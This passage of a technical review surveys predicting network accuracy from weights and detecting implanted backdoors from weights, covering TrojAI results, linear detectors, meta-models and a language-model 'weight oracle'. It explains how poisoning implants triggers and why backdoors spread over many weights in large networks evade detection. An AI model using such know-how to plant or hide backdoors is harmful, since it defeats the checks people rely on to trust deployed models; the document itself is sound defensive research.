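$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k} = \bar p_k - q_k,$$

where $\bar p_k$ is the average probability that the network gives to class $k$, and $q_k$ is the share of training examples in that class. Suppose the earlier layers pass on nothing useful about the image. The best remaining strategy is to give every class its share, which is 10% in CIFAR-10. Equal biases already achieve this, so training has no reason to move them apart.

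If this explanation is right, the threshold of 0.1 should not work for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs in which the largest class makes up about 19% of the examples. A failed network can still reduce its loss on SVHN by learning how common each class is. The other nine classes average about 9%, so the bias for the largest class should end up about $\ln(19/9) \approx 0.75$ above the others. Many SVHN networks do seem to have ended up always predicting the largest class.

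A failed network gives nearly the same answer for every image, so its accuracy is the share of images in one class. A weaker network still uses the image but makes more mistakes. The bias rule detects failed networks only on balanced data, and it cannot rank two networks that both work.

### How much of the score comes from the easy cases

Unterthiner and colleagues do not report an $R^2$ without the failed networks, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how much those networks raise it. Suppose that 30% of the CIFAR-10 networks failed, with an accuracy of 10%, and the other 70% average 32%. The standard deviation across all the networks is 11.7 points, so it must be about 7 points among the working ones. A predictor that could only distinguish failed networks from working ones would then have an $R^2$ of about 0.75.

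Under the same assumptions, if all the boosted trees' errors fall on working networks, the $R^2$ among those networks is about 0.94 for layer-wise statistics and 0.88 for raw weights, compared with 0.984 and 0.970 across all networks. About three-quarters of the overall $R^2$ would then come from separating working networks from non-working ones, but the trees would still predict most of the variation in accuracy among the working networks.

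The ranking scores give firmer evidence because they do not depend on the assumed 30%. If a collection is divided into two groups, whatever their sizes, at most about half of all pairs contain one network from each. A predictor that ordered those pairs correctly and guessed on the rest would therefore reach a Kendall's $\tau$ of about 0.5 at best. With layer-wise statistics, the trees reach 0.93 on CIFAR-10, so they must also be ranking the working networks against each other.

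### Rescaled and shuffled weights

Unterthiner and colleagues then altered the weights of 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 networks and measured how much this changed the accuracy predicted by the boosted trees that take all the raw weights as input.

| Change to the weights | Average change in predicted accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Shuffle within each convolutional layer, keeping weights and biases separate | 1.3 |
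| Multiply everything by 2 | 4.0 |
| Multiply everything by 10 or by 100 | 4.7 |
| Shuffle within the last layer, keeping weights and biases separate | 5.9 |
| Shuffle across the whole network | 11.0 |
| Multiply everything by 0.1 | 11.4 |
| Multiply everything by 0.001 | 13.5 |

The paper describes the predictor as invariant to scaling weights up, although a change of 4 to 5 points is more than twice the predictor's typical error. Scaling down probably has a different effect because trees test whether a weight lies above a threshold. Multiplying by 10 leaves most large weights on the same side, while dividing by 10 moves them towards zero and across many thresholds.

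The premise of the scaling test is also only partly correct. The paper states that multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network by the same positive number leaves its accuracy unchanged. That is exact only without biases. With one hidden neuron, doubling everything gives

$$2w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2w_1x + 2b_1) + 2b_2 = 4w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x+b_1) + 2b_2.$$

The first term has grown fourfold and the last only twofold, so their relative sizes change. About half the networks in the zoo use tanh instead of ReLU, and the claim does not hold for these even without biases. Accuracy may therefore have changed in some of the altered networks, and a good prediction for those networks should have changed too.

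Unlike the reorderings that preserve a network's function, randomly shuffling individual weights should ruin most working networks, although the paper does not report their accuracy after shuffling. Yet shuffling all three convolutional layers changes the predicted accuracy by only 1.3 points, less than the typical prediction error.

The trees' predictions evidently depend on the sizes of the convolutional weights and hardly at all on their arrangement, which determines the features a network detects. This fits with the success of layer-wise statistics, which ignore arrangement. It also means the predictor would give a good score to a scrambled network. That does not contradict the result, since the predictor is only meant for weights that training produces.

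### Ranking networks trained on other datasets

A predictor that relies on general traces of good training might also work for networks trained on unfamiliar data. To find out, Unterthiner and colleagues fitted boosted trees to the layer-wise statistics of one collection and applied them to the other three without adjustment. The predicted values were often far off, since most MNIST networks exceed 60% accuracy and no greyscale CIFAR-10 network does. The rankings held up much better, as these values of $\tau$ show. (Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.)

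| Predictor fitted to | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| SVHN | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

The scores for unfamiliar datasets run from 0.60 to 0.80, which means the trees order 80% to 90% of pairs correctly. Unterthiner and colleagues see this as a sign that well-trained weights share some properties across datasets.

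The predictor may transfer between datasets partly by detecting signs of a bad initialisation or an unsuitable optimiser. All four collections draw their training settings from the same ranges, and a setting that ruins training on one dataset is likely to ruin it on another. Networks trained under a different scheme could provide a harder test.

### Larger networks and the training-accuracy shortcut

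For that test, Unterthiner and colleagues used 216 ResNets from the 2019 collection of Jiang and colleagues, all trained on colour CIFAR-10, with 72 in each of three widths. The best reach 100% accuracy on their training images and 93% on new ones. The predictor had been fitted only to the small greyscale CIFAR-10 networks. It used the 14 statistics of the last layer, which have the same form in any CNN.

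| Kendall's $\tau$ between | Narrow ResNets | Medium ResNets | Wide ResNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and training accuracy | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Prediction and test accuracy | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Training accuracy and test accuracy | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

A $\tau$ of 0.28 means that 64% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.59 means that about 80% are. The paper describes all these values as significantly larger than zero. However, the collection has three seeds per combination of settings, so each column probably represents about 24 distinct cases, and the lowest scores are less certain than they look.

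The predictions follow training accuracy more closely than test accuracy at every width. The networks in the Small CNN Zoo are too small to overfit, so their training and test accuracies are nearly equal, and a predictor fitted to them cannot learn the difference. The ResNets do overfit, so their two accuracies differ. Unterthiner and colleagues take the result as a hint that the predictor estimates training accuracy and uses it as a shortcut to test accuracy.

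A rough calculation supports this for the wide networks. If predictions were related to test accuracy only through training accuracy, their correlation with test accuracy should be about the product of two other correlations, that between predictions and training accuracy and that between training and test accuracy. This rule holds for linear correlations and is only approximate for $\tau$. The products are 0.25, 0.48 and 0.32, and the measured values are 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32. Training accuracy accounts for the whole result in the wide networks, but not in the medium ones. In all three columns, ranking the networks by training accuracy would have predicted test accuracy better than using the weights.

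Predictors transfer less well to networks of a different size, even when the dataset stays the same. Unterthiner and colleagues trained another 10,000 fully connected networks on each of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with 8, 16, 32 or 64 neurons per hidden layer. Predictors tested on the size and dataset they were fitted to reached a $\tau$ between 0.91 and 0.94. On the next size up or down, they scored between 0.74 and 0.81, and a predictor fitted to CIFAR-10 networks with 8 neurons per layer scored 0.56 on those with 64. When the dataset changed as well, the scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.69.

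### Transformers, mixed architectures and hub models

There has been little room for progress on the original task. In 2020, boosted trees reached a $\tau$ of 0.93 using 56 statistics. That is within the range of the specialised encoders that Kozyra and Bronstein compare, on what appears to be the same collection.

The differences are clearer on larger networks. The next table compares the scores Kalogeropoulos and colleagues report for layer-wise statistics with the original result. The last column gives the best $R^2$ from any variant of their hierarchical graph encoder.

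| Collection | Statistics: $R^2$ | Statistics: $\tau$ | Hierarchical encoder: $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN Zoo, greyscale CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.93 | – |
| Small ViTs, MNIST | 0.989 | 0.879 | 0.998 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.890 | 0.837 | 0.952 |
| ViTs with 21 million weights, CIFAR-100 | 0.811 | 0.877 | 0.979 |
| ViTs of unseen architectures, CIFAR-100 | 0.554 | 0.795 | 0.962 |

$R^2$ and ranking accuracy can disagree badly. Predictions from weight statistics put about 6% of pairs in the wrong order for both the small and the large ViTs, but their $R^2$ is 0.989 for one group and 0.811 for the other. $R^2$ can therefore be near 1 even when a fair number of pairs are misranked, as one would expect when a few large differences in accuracy account for most of the total variation.

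On unseen architectures, the predictors rank networks by accuracy better than they estimate the accuracy values, much as they do when transferred between datasets. The hierarchical encoder largely corrects the errors in the estimates, at least when the new architectures are within the range of sizes it was trained on.

Kozyra and Bronstein report squared error for their own test on unseen transformer architectures, where the target is loss instead of accuracy. Comparing that error with the error from always guessing the training average gives a rough equivalent of $R^2$. This is 0.77 for their encoder and 0.55 for the best graph network on unseen architectures of familiar size, and 0.67 and 0.33 on architectures larger than any in the training set. Predicting the performance of a new, bigger design is still much harder than predicting that of another small CNN from a familiar family.

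Falk and colleagues trained an autoencoder on models from Hugging Face, a public hub, instead of a controlled zoo. To test it, they fitted a linear predictor to its embeddings of ResNet-18 networks. The predictor estimated test accuracy with an $R^2$ of 0.69 for CIFAR-10, 0.92 for CIFAR-100 and 0.90 for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Autoencoders trained on a single purpose-built zoo reached an $R^2$ between 0.92 and 0.96 on the same three tests.

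The networks in this test came from purpose-built zoos, so the result shows that an encoder can learn useful features from hub models, but not that it can predict a hub model's accuracy. The test also mixes checkpoints from epochs 1 to 25, and the same embeddings predict the epoch with an $R^2$ of 0.90 to 0.97. Some of the score for predicting accuracy therefore probably comes from recognising how long a network has trained.

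Unterthiner and colleagues cite more direct evidence about public models from Martin and Mahoney, who found that more complex statistics of weight matrices correlate well with the performance of leading vision and language models.

### Forecasting accuracy before training ends

Test data can measure a network's current accuracy, but not the accuracy a half-trained network will eventually reach. In one zoo of 192 ResNet-18 networks with different widths, Städeli and colleagues compared the networks' ranking at each epoch with their final ranking. The agreement fell from a $\tau$ of 0.81 at epoch 10 to 0.55 at epoch 50 before rising again. Stopping the weakest runs halfway could therefore easily discard the network that would have finished best.

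Städeli and colleagues therefore trained predictors on completed runs and used them to decide which runs in a new group to stop. They measured the gap in final accuracy between the best network in the group and the best one left running. Across three zoos of ResNets and ViTs with a wide spread in performance, selecting by current accuracy left an average gap of 6.4 points. Boosted trees reduced the gap to 0.5 points when given the history of accuracy and loss, to 0.17 when also given weight statistics, and to 0.18 when given weight statistics alone.

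In six zoos of small CNNs, the weights gave no such advantage. Selecting networks by current accuracy lost only 0.5 points, and trees with weight statistics did no better. Many of these networks reach such similar final accuracy that the choice among them hardly matters.

Städeli and colleagues caution that the statistics may partly reveal a network's configuration, such as its width, and that a baseline that uses the configuration directly is missing. The 2020 study had such a baseline, which reached an $R^2$ of 0.934 on greyscale CIFAR-10 using seven settings and no weights.

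## Detecting implanted backdoors from weights

Whether a network has a backdoor is harder to determine than its accuracy, because testing it on ordinary images does not reveal the backdoor. Attackers commonly implant backdoors by poisoning the training data. They stamp a trigger, such as a small white square, on some images and change those images' labels to a target class. The network learns to classify ordinary images correctly but to assign any image with the trigger to the target class.

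### Why a backdoor should mark the weights

The final layer of a classifier is a natural place to look. It turns the features $h$ that earlier layers extract from an image into a score for each class $k$, and the network chooses the class with the highest score:

$$s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k.$$

One step of plain gradient descent on an image with label $y$ changes the weights for class $k$ by

$$\Delta w_k = \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{k=y\} - p_k\big)\,h,$$

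where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. In many image classifiers, including ResNets, $h$ is an average of ReLU outputs, so none of its entries are negative. Every poisoned image therefore raises the weights for the target class and lowers those for all the others. Clean images have the same effect for their own classes, but in a balanced dataset these effects are about equal across classes. Poisoning gives one class extra increases. The expected result is a final-layer signature, in which the target class accumulates unusually large positive weights.

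An examiner could find the signature by checking whether the weights for one class stand out from the rest. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites Fields and colleagues (2021) as an example of outlier detection in weights.

The signature may not appear. Suppose a picture of a dog scores 12 for "dog" and 2 for "cat", and the attacker's target class is "cat", so the trigger has to close a gap of 10. If the trigger activates one feature with a value of 1, that feature's weight for "cat" must exceed its weight for "dog" by more than 10, which would be easy to spot. But if the earlier layers amplify the feature to 20, a difference of just over 0.5 is enough, and most of the backdoor's effect on the weights is in those earlier layers.

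Huster and colleagues found that the average norm of the weight tensors distinguished clean from backdoored ResNets from a detection competition no better than guessing. One might have expected the backdoored networks to have larger weights overall, because they must react strongly to a small trigger. Yet a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, classified 64% of held-out networks correctly when given each tensor's norm as a separate input. The norms therefore contain some information about the backdoor, although the researchers had no good explanation for why.

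Some backdoors may leave very little trace in a network's weights. In *MLDS*, Clemens (2021) trained classifiers to separate normal from backdoored versions of five kinds of small network, using 800 examples of each version. Most of the classifiers were highly accurate on four of the kinds, but not on the fifth, SingleInvert, whose normal and backdoored weights also formed no visible clusters.

### A linear detector, step by step

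Huster and colleagues test whether a linear classifier can separate clean from backdoored networks, using every weight as an input feature. They fit a separate classifier for each architecture, which requires a collection of labelled networks with that architecture. They leave out any tensor whose size varies between networks, so when the number of classes differs, the detector can't use the final-layer signature.

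Most of their test networks come from TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. It held a series of detection competitions, called rounds. Teams trained detectors on labelled networks, then submitted the detectors to a server that tested them on hidden networks. In most rounds, the organisers had fine-tuned all networks of the same architecture from a common reference model.

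The detector's first step is to subtract the reference model's weights. The second is to divide by the standard deviation, which for tensor $j$ gives

$$T_j \;\mapsto\; \frac{T_j - T_j^{\mathrm{ref}}}{\mathrm{sd}\big(T_j - T_j^{\mathrm{ref}}\big)}.$$

Subtraction alone only moves the origin, so it can't make two groups of networks easier to separate with a flat boundary. It becomes useful when combined with the division. Suppose fine-tuning typically changes the weights in a tensor by 0.001, and one weight moves from 0.500 to 0.503. The raw weight has changed by 0.6%. After both steps its value is 3, so it changed three times as much as is typical for its tensor.

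The third step selects tensors. A normalisation layer might have 64 weights and a word-embedding table 20 million, so the larger tensor could crowd out the smaller one even if the smaller is more informative. To prevent this, Huster and colleagues fit a separate logistic regression to each tensor, measure how well it classifies held-out training networks, and keep the 25 tensors whose regressions do best.

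The fourth step selects individual weights. For each weight $k$, the researchers compute the AUC it would achieve as a detector by itself, and they keep the 1,000 weights with the largest

$$\sigma_k = \left|\mathrm{AUC}_k - 0.5\right|.$$

An AUC far below 0.5 is as useful as one far above it, because the classifier can give that weight a negative coefficient.

Selecting from so many weights can also pick up chance patterns. With 20 clean and 20 backdoored networks, a weight unrelated to the backdoor would usually have an AUC between 0.32 and 0.68. But if 20 million such weights varied independently, the most extreme 1,000 would all have an AUC of roughly 0.85 or more, or 0.15 or less. A high AUC on the training networks is therefore weak evidence that a selected weight is informative, and testing whether it is requires networks that weren't used to select it.

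An optional step sorts the numbers in each tensor by size before weights are selected. Sorting matters most when the networks have no common starting point.

The last step fits a logistic regression to the selected numbers $x$. It estimates the probability of a backdoor as

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\cdot x + c)}},$$

where $a$ holds one coefficient per selected number and $c$ is a constant. For the TrojAI rounds, the researchers choose the strength of the penalty on large coefficients by holding out a random 10% of the training networks 30 times. They then fit the classifier to all the training networks.

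### Results in the TrojAI competitions

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes another way to detect backdoors from weights. A team at the International Computer Science Institute computed statistics of the weights in whole layers and separate channels, including means, extremes, norms, ranks and singular values (which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions). The team then used classifiers such as boosted trees to predict from these statistics whether a network had a backdoor.

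The table gives the AUC of both methods. The last column shows the best competing entry when Huster and colleagues wrote their paper. The figures for weight statistics may come from a different set of test networks.

| Round and task | Training networks | Architectures | Linear detector | Weight statistics | Best competing entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 144 | 2 | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
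| 11, image recognition | 288 | 3 | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 121 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 238 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 120 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 222 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The linear detector achieves an AUC between 0.89 and 1.00 on five of the six rounds, although Huster and colleagues used the same method on all of them and most competitors tailored theirs to each round. Subtracting the reference model accounts for part of this performance. Without the subtraction, the AUC falls from 0.96 to 0.90 in round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in round 15.

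In round 13, however, the test networks had different triggers from the training networks and came from a different distribution. The linear detector's AUC was 0.52, little better than guessing. The entry that reached 0.93 used a form of trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that sets off the backdoor.

AUC measures only how well a detector ranks networks. TrojAI also scored the detectors' estimated probabilities by cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers most heavily. Answering 50% every time gives a cross-entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The linear detector scored 1.14 in round 13, which is worse than that baseline. In round 16 it scored 0.69, no better than the baseline, even though it ranked 89% of pairs correctly.

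Weight statistics also did well in two of the three rounds on malware classifiers, with an AUC of 0.99 in rounds 12 and 17. In round 18, the AUC was only 0.72 and the cross-entropy was 0.97, so a high score in one round doesn't ensure a high score in a later round on the same kind of task.

The linear detector's performance also depends on the number of training networks. Round 9 combined three language tasks with three architectures, which left about 23 training networks for each combination, and many of the resulting classifiers performed poorly. When Huster and colleagues added networks from the released test set, the average AUC was 0.77 and every combination reached at least 0.6. They estimate that the method generally needs about 50 training networks per architecture.

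### Networks trained from scratch

Fine-tuned networks usually keep the neuron order of their reference model, so a given weight has a similar role in all of them. Networks that start from different random weights have no shared order. Huster and colleagues tested sorting on networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition with 250 labelled networks per task. The organisers trained these networks from scratch and designed the backdoors to be hard to detect. The table compares them with the fine-tuned networks from TrojAI's round 11.

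| Networks | Starting point | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer CNN, MNIST | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ViT, traffic signs | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, round 11 | reference model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, round 11 | reference model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| ViT, round 11 | reference model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

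Sorting the weights within each tensor improves detection from near chance to good for the small CNNs and the ViTs trained from scratch. The distribution of weights within each tensor must therefore be enough to reveal many of these backdoors.

Sorting isn't always necessary for networks trained from random initialisation. The networks in TrojAI's reinforcement-learning rounds also started from random weights, but the detector scored 1.00 in round 14 and 0.89 in round 16 without sorting, and sorting improved neither score. The paper does not explain why. The networks may have shared some initial weights, or the detector may have relied on tensors next to the inputs and outputs, whose order is fixed.

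The figures for the sorted detector in round 11 are inconsistent. The competition leaderboard gives it an AUC of 0.99 across all three architectures, while the breakdown by architecture gives 0.94, 0.80 and 0.81. Pooling the architectures can't explain the gap. If they are equally common and contain the same share of backdoored networks, a third of all clean–backdoored pairs come from within one architecture. Even if the detector ranked every other pair correctly, the overall AUC would be only

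$$\tfrac13 \times 0.85 + \tfrac23 \times 1 = 0.95.$$

The most favourable mix of the three architectures would raise this to 0.96, so the two sets of figures must come from different test networks or different versions of the procedure. The leaderboard used the server's hidden networks, but Huster and colleagues do not say which networks they used for the breakdown. The unsorted detector's figures are consistent, at 0.99 on the leaderboard and 0.96 to 1.00 in the breakdown.

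It is therefore uncertain how much detection worsens when fine-tuned networks are sorted. Huster and colleagues call the loss slight, which fits the leaderboard score for round 11 but not the breakdown. It also doesn't fit round 15, where sorting lowered the leaderboard score from 0.97 to 0.81.

### Neural meta-models for backdoors

A neural meta-model can learn its own features instead of relying on selected weights. Langosco and colleagues trained one on about 4,000 clean and backdoored CNNs that classify CIFAR-10 images. It was over 99% accurate when the test triggers came from the same distribution as the training triggers. For backdoors from outside that distribution, the published abstract reports "some success" but gives no figure.

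Kalogeropoulos and colleagues compared several encoders on their zoo of backdoored ResNet-18 networks. The zoo has 200 networks for each of three attacks. BadNets puts an opaque white 3×3-pixel patch in the corner of an image, Blended uses the same patch at 20% strength, and WaNet slightly warps the whole image. For each attack, they trained detectors to distinguish the backdoored networks from clean ones. In a further task, the detector had to classify each network as clean or as backdoored by one of the three attacks. The table gives the AUC.

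| Encoder | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Naming the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise statistics | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Graph network on all weights | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.553 | 0.959 |
| Hierarchical graph network | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.999 |
| Hierarchical graph network with a graph transformer | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The most complex encoder is nearly perfect, but layer-wise statistics do almost as well. The ordinary graph network does about as well as guessing on two attacks. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues suggest that it lacks an inductive bias suited to interactions between distant layers. However, the same kind of network does well at identifying which attack was used, a task where it trains on examples of all three. Too few training examples may therefore be part of the problem, since each single-attack detector had only about 140 backdoored networks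 to learn from.

These AUCs also make the detectors look more reliable than they would be in use. About 9% of the test networks appear to be backdoored, so a detector that labelled every network clean would be about 91% accurate. At the threshold used for the other scores, layer-wise statistics reached 97% accuracy on BadNets but missed 22% of the backdoored networks.

The detectors might also be recognising a change in the balance of the labels rather than a trigger. The zoo's clean twins do not prevent this, because poisoning changes the labels as well as the images. Each CIFAR-10 class normally has 10% of the images. If the attacker relabels a random 5% of the dataset as the target class, that class grows to about 14.5%, and if the attacker relabels 50%, it grows to 55%. A useful control would be to train networks on the same altered labels without any trigger. If a detector flagged those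 networks too, it would be responding to the labels.

### Backdoors unlike those in training

Someone examining a downloaded network does not know which attack, if any, its maker used. To test an unfamiliar trigger, Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks from scratch on Fashion-MNIST. Some had a checkerboard trigger, which changes only a few pixels, and others a faint watermark. Both triggers worked every time and left accuracy on ordinary images unchanged.

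The researchers trained the sorted linear detector on networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with the other. When trained on the watermark and tested on the checkerboard, it reached an AUC of 0.83 for fully connected networks and 0.97 for CNNs. In the opposite direction, it reached 1.00 and 0.99. Without sorting, the four scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.63. The sorted detector can therefore learn features that are not specific to one trigger. Changing the trigger was still a mild change, because the dataset, architectures and training procedure stayed the same. In round 13, a larger change in the test networks made the detector fail both with and without sorting.

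Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a detector without any backdoored examples. The detector is a language model with three billion weights, fine-tuned to answer questions about very small transformers. A learned linear layer converts each row of a transformer's weight matrices into a token, and the language model reads these tokens along with a question, such as whether the transformer has dead neurons.

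To train the oracle, the researchers generated about 4,400 transformers, many with deliberate faults such as added noise, neurons set to zero or amplified attention weights. To test a network, they asked the oracle 13 questions about it and combined the answers into a score. The oracle had an average AUC of 0.93 on networks whose trigger was a particular token in the first position, and an AUC of 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds of backdoor. The next table compares its results for each kind with those of two fixed statistics.

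| Backdoor | Total size of the weights | Attention statistic | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the first position | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| First position, trained to keep the fixed statistics near normal | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| First position, weakly trained | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |
| Trigger in the last position | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |

The attention statistic measures the strength of the path that carries information from one position to another. A trigger in the first position must use that path to affect the output, which the network reads from the last position. A trigger already in the last position can largely bypass the path, so the statistic does no better than guessing, while the oracle keeps some of its accuracy.

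The evidence for this advantage is limited. If the mixed test set had 50 backdoored networks, like the main one, it had only about a dozen of each kind, so each AUC has a standard error of around 0.08. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that one of the training faults also resembles a backdoor, since it makes a certain token favour a certain class wherever it appears. They also did not test whether a much smaller detector, trained on the same faults, would do as well as a language model.

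In another experiment, the researchers first taught the language model to carry out the transformers' calculations from their weights. Starting the oracle from these learned components made it more sensitive to one pathway but less sensitive to the others. Its AUC rose to 0.974 for triggers in the first position, but fell to 0.566 for those in the last position and 0.496 for weakly trained backdoors.

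All these transformers have only about 2,000 weights apart from their embeddings. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues warn that an adversary who knows how a detector works may also be able to weaken it.

### Large networks, new domains and language models

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller networks when reference models are available, but is much less effective on large and complex ones. Detection accuracy fell as network size increased, with the dataset and trigger type held constant. They suggest that a large network has more places to hide a backdoor, because many small changes can add up to a strong effect.

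A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a backdoor must add 10 to the target class's score, and that $n$ weights, each receiving an input of 1 from the trigger, share the work equally. Each weight changes by $10/n$, so the whole change has a length in weight space of

$$\sqrt{n}\times\frac{10}{n} = \frac{10}{\sqrt n}.$$

If ordinary differences between training runs move each weight by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, an ideal detector that knew the direction of the backdoor's change would find clean and backdoored models $100/\sqrt n$ standard deviations apart, where $n$ is the number of weights the backdoor changes. With 100 weights, this distance is 10 and the two groups are easy to separate. If an equally strong backdoor is spread over 10,000 weights, the distance is 1 and the best possible AUC is about 0.76.

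The fall in accuracy may have causes other than network size. Reese and colleagues point out that larger networks also produce more features, so the detector needs more training examples to avoid overfitting, and that some architectures may show backdoors more clearly than others. Their comparison therefore can't establish whether accuracy fell because backdoors leave a weaker mark in larger networks or because the detector had too little training data.

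A network's spare capacity may affect backdoor detection more than its number of weights does. In round 9's question-answering task, the linear detector did better on Electra and DistilBERT than on RoBERTa, a more complex language model. Huster and colleagues see this as support for the conjecture that a backdoor leaves clearer traces in a network whose task already uses most of its capacity. They suggest that developers could make poisoning easier to spot by using networks no larger than their tasks require.

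Detectors also transfer poorly between domains. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that works for images often fails for language, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods. Huster and colleagues did apply the linear detector to images, text and reinforcement learning without redesigning it, but they retrained it for every architecture. Each of its coefficients corresponds to a position in one architecture's list of weights or sorted values, so a detector trained on ResNets cannot be meaningfully applied to a language model.

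Reese and colleagues consider backdoor detection unsolved for large language models. The number of possible text inputs is enormous, and an attacker can use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as the trigger instead of a fixed word. In their view, this makes traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

The size of the input space is mainly a problem for methods that search for a trigger. A weight-based detector doesn't need to try any inputs, but large model sizes and scarce training examples still make its task difficult. None of the seven rounds for which the report gives weight-statistics results involved what would now be called a large language model. The language networks in round 15 answered questions about text, and the detector could learn from about 40 examples of each architecture. Training even that many clean and backdoored versions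 of a large language model would be expensive, although using small adapters lowers the cost.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Weight-based detectors usually learn from networks labelled "clean" or "backdoored", but a clean label means only that nobody deliberately planted a backdoor. Reese and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce similar vulnerabilities, which they call natural trojans. If nearly all the cows in a dataset stand on grass, for example, a network may learn to use grass as evidence for a cow. Someone who discovers such a shortcut may be able to exploit it as they would a planted trigger.

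If some networks in the clean group have strong accidental shortcuts, they complicate both the training and the evaluation of detectors. A detector that recognises shortcuts will flag these networks, and the benchmark will count them as false alarms. A detector could score better by learning traces of the researchers' poisoning method, such as an unusual balance of labels, but it would then be less useful for finding other flaws.

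Whether a detector should flag an accidental shortcut depends on what the user wants to know. Such a shortcut is a false alarm for someone investigating sabotage, but it may matter as much as a planted one to someone deciding whether a network is safe to deploy. The oracle of Kabra and colleagues is closer to the second purpose. One of its questions is whether the network has learned a shortcut tied to a particular input, and a "yes" counts as suspicious whatever the shortcut's origin.

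### When backdoors are rare

In most benchmarks, a large share of the networks have backdoors. Backdoors might be far rarer in a public collection, so even a good detector could produce more false alarms than correct detections.

Suppose 1 network in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, meaning that it flags 95% of backdoored networks and passes 95% of clean ones. Among 100,000 networks, these are the expected results:

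| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

The probability that a flagged network really has a backdoor is

$$\frac{95}{5{,}090} \approx 1.9\%.$$

If 1 in 1,000 networks is backdoored, about 53 of every 54 networks the detector flags are clean. On a benchmark where half the networks are backdoored, 95% of its flags would be correct. The detector is still useful at the lower rate, because a flag raises the probability of a backdoor about nineteenfold and a pass lowers it to about 1 in 19,000. A flag is a reason to examine a network more closely, but it isn't enough to conclude that the network is backdoored.

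The published detectors would also produce mostly false alarms if 1 in 1,000 networks were backdoored. For triggers in the first position, the oracle detected 94% of backdoored networks but also flagged 20% of clean ones, so fewer than 1 in 200 of its flags would be correct. The reported scores for layer-wise statistics on BadNets imply a detection rate of 78% and a false-alarm rate of only about 1%, but about 92% of the flags would still be false.

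An AUC close to 1 doesn't remove the problem. If the scores of clean and backdoored networks follow two normal curves with the same spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.99 finds about 58% of backdoored networks while flagging 1 clean network in 1,000, and one with an AUC of 0.96 finds about 27% at the same false-alarm rate. In the example above, the detector with an AUC of 0.99 would find about 58 of the 100 backdoored networks and raise about 100 false alarms.

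Researchers also need many clean networks to establish that a false-alarm rate is this low. A detector that raises no false alarms on 300 clean networks could still have a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would mean about 1,000 false alarms in a collection of 100,000.

A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a user checks all 5,090 flagged networks with another detector that has the same sensitivity and specificity but independent errors. Both detectors would flag about 90 backdoored and 250 clean networks, so the probability of a backdoor would rise from 1.9% to about 27%. Two detectors that read the same layer-wise statistics would probably share many errors, so a second flag would raise the probability much less.

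## Reading what a language model was fine-tuned to do

A backdoor detector estimates the probability that a model contains a backdoor, but someone deciding whether to use a fine-tuned language model may also want to know what the fine-tuning taught it. Several recent studies try to recover topics, skills and even written instructions. They analyse the weight difference (the fine-tuned weights minus the reference model's weights) or a LoRA adapter, which stores such a difference in compact form, rather than the model's full weights.

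### Why read only the difference

The linear backdoor detector subtracts the reference model's weights from the weights of models fine-tuned from it. This removes what the fine-tuned models have in common and leaves what the fine-tuning changed.

An adapter is also far smaller than the model it modifies. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d_{\text{out}} \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d_{\text{in}}}.$$

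The number $r$ is the adapter's rank. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With $r = 8$, $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536.

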